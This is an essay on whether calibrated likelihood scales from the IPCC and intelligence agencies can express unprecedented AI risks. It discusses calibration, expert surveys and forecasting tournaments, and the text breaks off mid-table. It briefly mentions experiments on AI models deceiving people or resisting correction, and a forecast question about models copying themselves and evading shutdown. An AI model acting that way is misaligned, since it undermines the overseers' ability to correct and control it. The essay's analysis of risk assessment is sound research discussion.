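# Whether calibrated likelihood terms suit unprecedented AI risks

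## How calibrated likelihood scales work and when their rules allow a likelihood term

A calibrated likelihood term is a phrase, such as "very unlikely", that a published scale ties to a range of probabilities. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts use these terms because their readers have to act on uncertain judgements, and because people read different odds into the same everyday word. The best-known scales are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and of the US and UK intelligence services.

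Calibrated likelihood terms are hard to apply to risks from artificial intelligence (AI) that have never occurred, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system, because there are no past cases to count and the evidence can change within months. It helps to start with the conditions that climate scientists and analysts must meet before they may write "likely" or "unlikely".

### Kent's problem

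The scales go back to a misunderstanding in Washington. In March 1951 the US intelligence community issued an estimate that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalled that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who with his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

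That last result troubled Kent more than the reader's confusion did, because people who had worked on a sentence together had agreed on a phrase but not on the judgement it expressed.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to give words of likelihood fixed meanings. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but gave up because intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and used five terms: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

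Kent left the word "possible" out of the table. Analysts were to use it, with no adjective in front of it, for something important that was neither certain nor impossible and for which the evidence gave no basis for odds. The earliest of these vocabularies therefore already had a term for events that could not be given a probability. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark's companion survey of 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, found broad agreement on "likely" and "probable" but none on "possible".

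Kent never got the table adopted. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision, and he settled for persuading people one at a time. Formal rules on uncertainty came decades later, after the attacks of September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to the US National Intelligence University, Congress required evaluators in 2004 to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed their uncertainties, and a 2007 directive, ICD 203, made that a standard for analysts.

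### The scales in use today

The IPCC's scale comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The American scale is in the current version of ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The UK government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) produced the British scale, the "probability yardstick", and gives its current ranges in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

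| IPCC | ICD 203 (US) | PHIA yardstick (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% |
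| Likely: 66–100% | Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: about 55–75% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% |

The scales share words such as "unlikely" but define them differently. An American analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", and an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". An event with a 5% chance is "unlikely" only on the IPCC scale, where it is also "very unlikely".

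The IPCC's ranges overlap because most of them run all the way to one end of the scale. "Likely" means at least 66%, so it remains true of something that is 99% probable. The rule for authors is to choose the wording that conveys the most information, and a reader can reasonably take a bare "likely" as a sign that the authors could not defend "very likely". The American ranges instead meet end to end. The British ones leave gaps, for instance between 20% and 25%, and no British term covers an exactly even chance. PHIA marks most of its boundaries as approximate, which softens the gaps, but an analyst whose best estimate is 22% still has to move it up or down. ("Realistic possibility", incidentally, is just the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to ban.)

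All three scales are coarse for very small probabilities. The IPCC and PHIA each use the same term for a chance of one in two hundred as for one in a million, and the American ranges go no lower than 1%. For a very harmful event, the difference between one in two hundred and one in a million can determine how much to spend on preventing it.

Analysts may not always follow the scales. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny share of them used the ICD 203 framework, and that most analysts simply wrote "likely" or "unlikely". This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a directive does not by itself change what people mean by a word. The writer proposes four terms in place of seven. In the UK, PHIA's common analytical standards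 state that analysts who depart from the yardstick should explain what their alternative terms mean.

### Calibration

Tying a likelihood term to a probability range makes clear what the writer means, but the writer may still be wrong. Probabilities are calibrated when they match outcomes, so events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. If about ten of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If thirty happen, the forecasts were much too low. A single event is almost no evidence either way, since things with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Ten events are not much better. If each has a 10% chance, the probability that none happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each has a 20% chance, it is still about 11%. So when none of the ten happens, the forecaster could be right or could be wrong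 by a factor of two. With a hundred events, the two cases are easier to tell apart, because about ten should happen in one and about twenty in the other. Rarer events require far more forecasts, since a hundred events with a 1% chance each will produce no occurrence more than a third of the time.

Checking calibration requires many statements whose outcomes are known. A claim that some AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" before a given date will provide only one such outcome. A good record on other questions is a reason to listen to the forecaster, but it does not test this claim. The forecaster also cannot start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, unless someone can identify those cases.

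### Confidence

A probability doesn't indicate how well-founded it is. A coin toss and a match between two unfamiliar football teams might both get 50%, but a little news about the teams would change the estimate for the match, while hardly anything would change the estimate for the coin. All three institutions therefore use a separate confidence rating to judge the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a statement.

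IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement on it as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence should rise as evidence and agreement rise, but Mastrandrea and colleagues let author teams assign different levels to the same combination. They also tell authors not to read confidence as a probability, and to leave a "traceable account" in the chapter so that others can follow the judgement.

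The British rating has three levels and depends on the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and what PHIA calls complexity and volatility, which includes how quickly the situation is changing. That last criterion could lower the rating for a subject like AI even when the sources are good.

The IPCC's 2013 summary of the physical science uses both scales in one sentence, which describes 1983 to 2012 in the Northern Hemisphere as "likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1400 years (medium confidence)". Most of those centuries had no thermometers, so scientists must infer temperatures from tree rings and similar traces. "Likely" means the probability that the finding is true is at least 66%. "Medium confidence" rates the evidence and how well it agrees. It does not lower the 66%, but it warns the reader that the probability itself rests on middling support. The warning is deliberate,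 because IPCC authors may leave confidence unstated when it is high or very high.

That sentence would break ODNI's rules for American analysts, which forbid stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion between them.

### What authors may report at each level of knowledge

In the 2010 guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also distinguish six levels of how much an author team may claim, depending on what it knows. For these levels they cite a 2005 paper by Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai on deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The levels are easier to follow with an example, such as future rainfall in an imaginary region.

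- Level A: the variable is ambiguous, or scientists poorly understand the processes behind it or cannot measure them. Perhaps nobody can tell whether the region will become wetter or drier. Authors assign no confidence level at all. They report only the state of the evidence and agreement, for example "limited evidence, low agreement", and explain which factors govern the outcome.
- Level B: the direction is clear but the size is not. The region will become wetter, by an unknown amount. Authors give a confidence level if they can, and otherwise report evidence and agreement.
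- Level C: authors know the order of magnitude, say tens of millimetres a year and not hundreds. The same options apply, and authors should also state their assumptions. If the result depends heavily on one of these, they should rate their confidence in it too.
- Level D: authors can give a range, such as 20 to 60 millimetres, from quantitative analysis or expert judgement. This is where likelihood terms first become permissible. Authors attach a likelihood or a probability to the range when possible, and otherwise give only a confidence level.
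- Level E: authors can determine a probability for a variable, for a range of outcomes or for the occurrence of an event. They may draw on repeated observations, on runs of many models or on expert judgement. They assign a likelihood, and their confidence in it should be high or very high.
- Level F: authors can determine a whole probability distribution, through statistics or a formal quantitative survey of experts. They show the curve or its percentiles and quantify its tails as far as possible. The condition about confidence is the same as at level E.

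The IPCC guidance permits expert judgement as a basis from level D upwards, so a lack of past frequencies does not by itself bar an author from using a likelihood term. But a possible AI catastrophe is an event, which places it at level E, where the authors' confidence should be high. Although experts can always produce a number, it is much harder to settle whether the evidence and agreement behind it would earn "high confidence". Where evidence is limited and agreement low, authors should report only that. The guidance also rules out using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

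Two further provisions matter for rare and severe events. Where one finding depends on another, authors should consider judging each separately, so they can express high certainty about an effect and much lower certainty that its cause will occur. They should also give information on the tails of a distribution, with numbers when possible and qualitatively when not. Once a quantified scale exists, findings that do not fit it are easier to omit or delete. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on the IPCC, recounts that the Fourth Assessment Report, which preceded the second provision, left the rapid flow of ice sheets out of its assessment. The report noted the omission, but rapid flow could greatly raise the upper end of sea-level rise. The same chapter describes how, at the 2021 approval meeting, Saudi Arabia's delegation regularly pressed to delete text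 whose uncertainty the authors could not quantify or at least clarify.

Authors have not always followed the rules either. The sentence about the warmest thirty years pairs a likelihood with medium confidence, which seems to conflict with the condition at level E. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

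The IPCC does not appear to have replaced the 2010 guidance for its Seventh Assessment Report, now in preparation. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), prepared for an IPCC workshop in February but not endorsed by the IPCC, still cites the guidance as the source for confidence statements. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026), which Mastrandrea co-authored, suggests an updated framework for evidence on whether policies work. The first draft of the physical science volume was out for expert review from August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). On 4 December, Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that governments had again put off agreeing when the finished reports will appear.

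## Whether a risk without precedent can be given a probability

The IPCC lets authors use expert judgement when they have no frequencies to count, but some judgements may have so little basis that expressing them as numbers adds nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of human extinction from AI have this problem.

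The two Princeton computer scientists object only to using such forecasts in public policy. They accept that a person can in principle give a probability to a unique event. But they argue that a government owes people reasons for restricting what they may do, so a forecaster whose number supports a restriction must be able to justify that number to a sceptic. They see only three ways to do that: induction from past cases, deduction from a model, and the forecaster's own judgement. They think all three fail for AI.

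### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases the insurer treats as comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no reference class is simply the correct one, and that AI differs from car accidents only in degree. Geopolitics falls between the two. No country had left the euro by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

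Different reference classes can give opposite answers. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), counts about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed humanity, for a base rate of about 0%. He also counts about a dozen times when a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species that then wiped it out, for a base rate of about 100%. Alexander defends neither count. Choosing between them takes an argument about what AI is like, and the base rate adds little to that argument.

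Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against AI extinction probabilities, cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's point that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, including the view that a probability is just a degree of belief. Election forecasters also have to choose a reference class, but the plausible choices usually give answers much closer together than they do for AI extinction.

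Even a good reference class may not support estimates for events far more extreme than those it contains. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The largest attacks in the data are about a thousand times the size of the smallest, and the curve has to be extended to an event ten million times larger still. A slight bend in the curve would cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

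Smaller AI failures have begun to accumulate. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses three, including a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. If companies report enough of these incidents, researchers could estimate a base rate for breaches. The institute warns, however, that the European rules may let some go unreported. Using breaches to estimate the probability of a permanent loss of control would still require an extrapolation like titotal's, but with less data and a technology that keeps changing.

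### Models

A lack of precedent doesn't always rule out a sound estimate. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilisation, yet astronomers can estimate the odds of one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how frequency falls as energy rises, and then extend the relationship to large impacts. Data from nuclear tests, with some physical assumptions, indicate how large an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because it concerns a purely physical system. (Whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid is another matter, as titotal notes.)

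AI risk depends on technical progress and on how companies and governments behave, and nobody has a comparable model of those. In the contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates nevertheless combined a series of conditional probabilities and estimated the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the estimate is only as reliable as the judgements that went into it, and Bates warns that such an average misleads when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

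Chains like this also go wrong when the steps depend on each other. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage has shown some of the strength needed for the next. If the chance were 50% at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, the product would be 16%. Someone who splits an AI catastrophe into steps faces the same problem, but has no past cases to show how closely the steps are linked.

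A forecaster who uses any model also has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and the model cannot provide that probability.

### Judgement and track records

The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers". These estimates vary widely and can depend on how the question is asked. In a survey cited by titotal, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the researchers asked for odds, with examples of rare events, instead of a percentage.

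A forecaster who can't explain a number might still point to a good record. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that when a well-calibrated forecasting team says 17%, a trader would do better relying on that figure than on a number picked at random, whether or not we call it a probability. Cosmos Institute answers that the team earned its calibration on short-term questions with comparable cases and quick feedback, so its record is no evidence that it can forecast an event unlike any of them.

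Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on statistical grounds, that a habit of overestimating rare risks is undetectable in practice. They compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so overestimates every event less likely than that. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F outscores G under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

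That claim is too strong. F and G answer different sets of questions, and a total score mixes the rare events with all the others, so luck on the common ones hides the small difference between F and G. An evaluator could look only at the events to which G gave 1%. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about ten out of two thousand would happen, rather than the twenty or so expected if G were calibrated. Two thousand is a lot of questions, but people could ask that many. Telling one in a thousand from one in a million would take more. The obstacle Cosmos Institute identified would still remain, because none of the rare events an evaluator collected would be much like losing control of an AI.

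Molly Hickman, who worked on the forecasting platform Metaculus, defended the numbers on other grounds. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argued that people make claims about unprecedented events anyway, with words such as "negligible", and that a number makes the claim clear enough to discuss. A number also lets others see how the estimate changes. Metaculus forecasters, for example, put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, before the invasion on 24 February. Commentators in the same weeks were writing that Russia probably wouldn't invade.

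That question was settled within months, but an extinction forecast won't be. Hickman's better argument is that people who give numbers have to say what would change their minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts AI extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would move to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Her example also shows, unintentionally, that inconsistencies are easier to catch in numbers. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in a hundred thousand to the sceptic's current estimate, which is ten times the total they gave. Nobody could have caught this if the sceptic had said "negligible". But this check tests only consistency, and consistent numbers can still be badly wrong.

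### If nobody knows

Alexander argued in a 2023 post that unreliable estimates are no reason to relax. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that we should therefore go ahead. Alexander replied that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, we would have no base rate and no theory, but nobody would take comfort from that.

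Ignorance is no reason to give a high number either. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, trying to be modest, gives a 5% chance to a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. How ignorance should affect an estimate depends on what normally happens. Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, separates fields such as modern aviation, where things go right by default and a disaster takes several failures at once, from fields where things go wrong by default. Someone who doesn't know the details can be fairly reassured in the first kind of field but should be alarmed in the second. People who disagree about AI often disagree about which kind of field it is.

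Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they put the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI development. For that reason they set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. Yet they also say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is a judgement of likelihood about the same unprecedented future. A burden of proof can settle what a government may do while the evidence is poor, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small, so an author couldn't cite it to support the term "very unlikely".

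### Knight and Keynes against Ramsey and Savage

Long before AI, economists and philosophers debated whether a risk without precedent can be given a probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, as an insurer does. He used "uncertainty", now called Knightian uncertainty, for cases where we don't know this, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and belongs to no group.

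Keynes (1937) wrote in *The General Theory of Employment* that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention. He added that people still have to act, and behave as if they had done the calculation.

Frank Ramsey had already proposed a way to get a number from that behaviour. In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) measured a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they would accept a bet. The odds must be coherent, meaning that nobody could use them to guarantee the person a loss. Suppose someone offers two tickets, one for 30p that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and one for 60p that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who buys both spends 90p and collects £1 whatever the weather. To prevent this,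 the two prices must add up to £1, just as the laws of probability require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently. The statistician Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 from bets to choices in general, and *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* credits him with persuading economists that rational people should act as though they held a probability for every event.

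If Ramsey and Savage are right, a coherent person always has a probability for an AI catastrophe, however little the person knows. But coherence is a weak requirement. A person who gives the catastrophe 1% and its absence 99% meets it, and so does one who gives them 40% and 60%. Bets are also an awkward measure of belief in extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Savage's approach can use other choices, such as how much someone would pay for a precaution, but that amount also depends on how bad the person thinks the outcome is and how well they think the precaution works.

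Knight conceded that when someone faces a single isolated case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. He doubted that sensible people treat many cases as isolated, but allowed one exception, for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. An existential risk presents everyone with that kind of decision at once. Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty therefore doesn't excuse a government from weighing the risk, but it does bear on what an assessment may claim, because a number that guides one person's choice may have no basis that would persuade anyone else.

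### Choosing without a single probability

One response is to stop trying to assign a probability. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND Corporation study, Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a method for making decisions under deep uncertainty, when experts may not even agree on a model. They test each policy in many simulated futures, find the ones in which it fails badly, and revise the policy. They aim for a policy that does tolerably well in most of the futures, even if another would do better in the one that seems most likely.

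Proposals for AI increasingly take this form. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their own assumptions are wrong. They develop this idea in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), recommending better defences for hospitals and power grids and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders in preference to limits on what AI companies may release. The policy proposal *Radical Optionality* would have governments build the capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios.

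Judgments of likelihood are still needed, though. *Radical Optionality* assumes "a real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years, which is close to the phrase that caused Kent trouble in 1951. Some policies also help in one future and hurt in another. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that open releases of AI models would make society more resilient if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Deciding on such policies requires some view of which future is more likely.

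### Ranges that widen with confidence

Another response is to give a range or set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, where the evidence does not support a single figure. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. A range around 50% can explain this preference, but a single probability cannot, because they would have to think red and black each less than 50% likely in the second urn.

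Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed a way to connect such ranges with the IPCC's confidence ratings. Under their proposal, report authors sort all the probability distributions they regard as possible into tiers by plausibility. The most plausible tier gives a narrow range for an event's probability, with modest confidence. Adding the next tier widens the range and raises the confidence. Report authors could therefore give two ranges for the same event without contradicting themselves, just as a person might be fairly sure that a train will arrive within ten minutes and very sure that it will arrive within the hour.

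Here is how that might look for an AI catastrophe before some given date. All the percentages are invented.

| Confidence | Range | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–5% | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
| Medium | 0.3–15% | Unlikely (0–33%) |
| High | 0.01–40% | None |

The first range fits inside "very unlikely", and also inside "extremely unlikely" (0–5%), which IPCC reports have used in addition to the seven standard terms. The second runs past 10%, so authors have to use the broader term "unlikely". The third starts near zero and ends above 33%, so no term covers it. The American and British scales have narrower bands, so no single term on either covers even 0.3 to 15%.

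This creates a problem because, under the IPCC's own rules, authors should have high confidence before they attach a likelihood to an event. In the example, the only range they can give with high confidence is the wide one, which has no matching likelihood term. Authors could write "very unlikely (low confidence)", but a hurried reader will remember only "very unlikely". The wide range also doesn't determine what a government should do, because a government that guards against the worst case will act on the 40%, while one that demands proof before it restricts anybody will act on the 0.01%.

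*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical critique, argues that the scheme is unworkable even for climate science. If the distributions represent what authors might reasonably believe given all the evidence, then the authors need a full set of them and a principled way to rank them. The critique finds no such ranking method, and few attempts to combine all the evidence even for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, which scientists have studied for decades. Authors could instead rank the curves in published studies, but each curve usually reflects only part of the evidence, and the resulting ranges would have no clear meaning. Authors assessing AI would have even less to rank because there are few models, so they would mostly be ranking the people who gave estimates. The scheme is still useful for testing a draft sentence, because authors can ask how far the range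 would have to widen before they were highly confident in it, and whether any likelihood term would still fit.

### The ice-sheet precedent

The IPCC has had to write about a possible catastrophe with no agreed probability. Its Fourth Assessment left out rapid ice-sheet flow, but the physical science volume of its Sixth, published in 2021, covers it. Under very high emissions, the volume gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about ice-sheet processes. This statement is rated low confidence and has no likelihood term. Elsewhere the volume lists ice-sheet collapse among "low-likelihood" outcomes, but that label is not on the calibrated scale, and the IPCC's glossary lets it cover events whose probability is poorly known.

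This wording looks like a good model for a sentence about losing control of AI. Such an event would be severe, nobody has observed one, and experts cannot agree on how likely it is. The wording lets the report include the danger without making up a probability.

But the ice-sheet sentence draws on a lot of physics. Glaciologists know how much ice there is, and therefore the most the sea could rise. They have geological evidence that seas were higher in warmer periods. They disagree about particular processes, such as how fast tall ice cliffs would collapse, but they can say which observations would help settle the disagreement. The sentence also assumes a stated emissions scenario, which separates uncertainty about the ice from uncertainty about what people will do. AI has no agreed equivalent, because developers work on controlling their systems as part of building them, and nobody can say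 what AI development without any safety effort would look like.

Without that support, "cannot be ruled out" is a very weak claim, since it is also true of an alien landing. Authors who use it about AI would have to supply an equivalent to the ice-sheet physics: the route by which people might lose control, the conditions it requires, and the test results that make each step more or less plausible. Some of this exists. Cosmos Institute, although hostile to extinction probabilities, points to experiments on whether AI models deceive people or resist correction, which could find that they do or that they don't. But nobody has an accepted way to get from those results to the chance, or even the scale, of the final outcome, whereas the ice-sheet authors could at least give a height in metres. Loss of control is nearer level A on the IPCC's ladder, where authors do not assign even a confidence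 level.

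## What expert surveys and forecasting tournaments supply, and how their numbers have aged

Several research groups have asked experts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The estimates depend on whom the researchers ask, how they word the question and what they count as a catastrophe. Many of the estimates date from 2022 and 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

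From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. About thirty of the experts specialized in AI, and the others worked on biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general.

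The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for being right, so they ran the tournament in four stages. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, these stages rewarded participants for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers also tried paying participants for predicting what the others would say.

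80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction meant that no more than about 5,000 people were left alive. Individual estimates varied much more than the medians, and the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero.

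Four months of argument did little to close the gap. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the change in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). On one of the few questions where the answers drew closer, apparently this one, the difference fell from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5, but the experts' figure remained about ten times the superforecasters'. If those rough numbers are right, both groups roughly halved their estimates, and the gap narrowed only in absolute terms.

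Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants' disagreement would be puzzling if they had been weighing clues impartially. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, with little risk of embarrassment on questions that would not resolve for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run but not short-run forecasts, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The organisers add in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is rather than about AI in particular.

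The expert figure may also reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. A commenter on the announcement said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The institute later tried a more intensive debate with 22 people. The worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments, but they barely converged. Both groups did, however, give about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the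 worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about timing, so a likelihood statement with no date could make the two groups appear to agree.

The institute also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups together. The best one would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average. Another was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

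### Checking the short-term forecasts

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* shows the clearest errors in forecasts about AI, because AI improved faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
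|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

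The forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Over all 38 questions, the experts (each scored on their own field) and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change. That rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, but it would fail to predict a disaster that did.

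The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found that the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero.

The extinction figures remain untested, and even the outcome in 2100 would hardly test them. The experts gave a 3% chance that AI causes extinction and the superforecasters gave 0.38%, which leaves a 97% and a 99.62% chance that it does not. If humanity survives, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to one, which is almost no evidence for either side. Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

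It seems reasonable for superforecasters whose low estimates of extinction risk depended on slow AI progress to raise them now, since progress has been faster than they forecast. But Morris notes that the superforecasters and experts agreed on many of the short-term questions while disagreeing strongly about extinction, so different expectations about speed can't fully explain the gap. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists; the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

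### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has questioned far more people, but much more briefly, in surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, for which about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals were contacted and 2,778 responded. Each respondent who reached the extinction question saw one of three versions, chosen at random. All three asked about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

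| What causes the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
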